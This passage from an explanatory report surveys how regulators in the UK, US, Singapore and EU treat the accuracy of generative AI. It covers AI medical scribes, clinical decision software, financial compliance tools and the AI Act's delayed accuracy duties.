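Ontario's Auditor General cited England as an example because NHS England's April 2025 guidance told hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices. That position changed two months after the audit, when the MHRA published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) on 29 July. Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review. The same applies to software that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record.

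Whether a scribe is a medical device depends on the maker's intended purpose. A scribe becomes a device if it offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. It also becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis, even if it works exactly like an unregulated scribe. A hallucinated diagnosis does not by itself change a product's status, because the maker did not intend it. The MHRA expects makers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before they rely on warnings, but its guidance does not cover how to use products that are not devices.

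This boundary could affect how developers treat clinical inference. In the MHRA's example, software that suggests billing and diagnosis codes stays outside the rules if it matches terms that someone said aloud and does not deduce diagnoses. A scribe designed to add "peptic ulcer disease" when nobody had named the condition might fall under them. Requiring literal grounding would then have a legal advantage, although it would also reject some useful notes.

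The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that the decision places responsibility on individual clinicians and hospitals. It also warns that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently. The objection has merit because no device regulator now asks for evidence that the most common scribes are accurate.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires users to review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, define their own measures of accuracy, audit notes regularly and collect monitoring data independently of the supplier. It gives 99.9% as an example target for system availability but leaves the accuracy target to the buyer.

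NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. A hospital that treats the registry as proof of accuracy would repeat the mistake that the two Ontario doctors describe.

On the day of the MHRA decision, NHS England sent boards further instructions in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter co-signed by the head of the MHRA. The letter states that users remain responsible for validating AI-written text, and requests contracts that let hospitals monitor performance and audit suppliers, including when the underlying model changes. A hospital could use such a clause to rerun its labelled test set before each update and refuse any that fails.

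Relying on human review is the weak point, because physicians miss many errors in AI drafts. The second Airlock report warns that human oversight may become less effective over time, because users tend to check less carefully as they get used to an accurate system. NHS England proposes to track how much clinicians edit each summary, but fewer edits could mean that reviewers are tired or that the summaries have improved.

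### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relaxed its position on some software that advises clinicians. Its new guidance, published on 6 January 2026, replaced a stricter 2022 version (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). To stay outside device regulation, such software must meet several conditions, including that a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

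The FDA now also intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define this phrase. A day after announcing this policy, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

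The independent-review condition is easier to meet with checks that show their evidence. Clinicians can compare a recommendation with the guideline sentence that supports it, but a grounding score of 0.92 gives them no evidence to review. Even a correct citation does not help much if they have no time to open it.

The FDA is still deciding what its rules should be for generative AI that counts as a medical device. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper with 26 questions, and it took comments until 19 October. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

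In its announcement, the FDA compares one possible approach to the way physicians train and qualify. A product would first take benchmark tests and then show in clinical use that it performs as intended. The agency is considering a new method because it is concerned that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

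The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The quality of monitoring would then matter more, because doctors' reports alone would understate the error rate. If the FDA adopted an approach based on examinations, it would also have to decide what counts as a pass, which could become the first official threshold of this kind.

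### Financial regulators

Financial regulators have largely applied their general rules to generative AI. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded them that its rules apply to AI tools as they do to other technology. It added that firms using such tools to supervise staff should consider the model's accuracy and reliability. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA discusses hallucinations and suggests that firms test AI tools before use and monitor prompts and outputs afterwards.

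FINRA's rules prohibit false or misleading communications with the public, whether a person or a program drafts them. If a broker's AI assistant gives a fund's fee as 0.54% when the fee in the prospectus is 0.45%, a low average error rate would be a poor defence. A grounding check can help the firm prevent such an answer, but an answer that passes could still be misleading if it is outdated or incomplete.

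US banks have long relied on SR 11-7, guidance on models that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Under this guidance, banks should check whether a model's design is sound, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. People independent of the developers should be able to challenge the results. For a grounding check, this would mean having independent reviewers validate it on the bank's own labelled answers.

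SR 11-7 defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, a definition that fits a credit score better than a chatbot's answer. It also predates generative AI by more than a decade. A bank therefore has to check whether its supervisor's current guidance covers language models before using SR 11-7 as its standard.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan to introduce AI-specific rules. It relies on existing duties, such as the requirement to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on senior managers' accountability. The FCA also runs a scheme that supports firms testing AI in live markets. Under this approach, a bank has to justify its threshold by the effect on customers, so it needs evidence about the answers it blocks as well as the errors it releases.

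In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed more detailed guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI. Firms would list their uses of AI, rate the risk of each, and match testing, human oversight and monitoring to that rating. A tool that summarizes internal meetings could then have looser checks than one that tells customers about charges.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes a legal duty of accuracy only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life but does not give a number. Developers must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

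This duty would expose some gaps in today's product documents. A developer that advertises that its system "reduces hallucinations" would also have to state a measured level of accuracy. The figure could still mislead, because a developer might report balanced accuracy on a public benchmark while a hospital needs the sensitivity for wrong doses in its own notes.

In finance, the Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that price life or health insurance. In healthcare, it includes systems used for emergency triage and those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. A chatbot that only answers questions about a fund's fees would not normally be high-risk under these categories.

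A scribe's status depends first on whether it is a medical device under EU law. The British decision does not settle this, and Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology (AI scribes)* describes continuing uncertainty about how the EU will treat such products. The EU rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so the same scribe could have different statuses in Belfast and London.

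The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital or bank that wants a supplier to declare a system's accuracy has to write that requirement into the contract.
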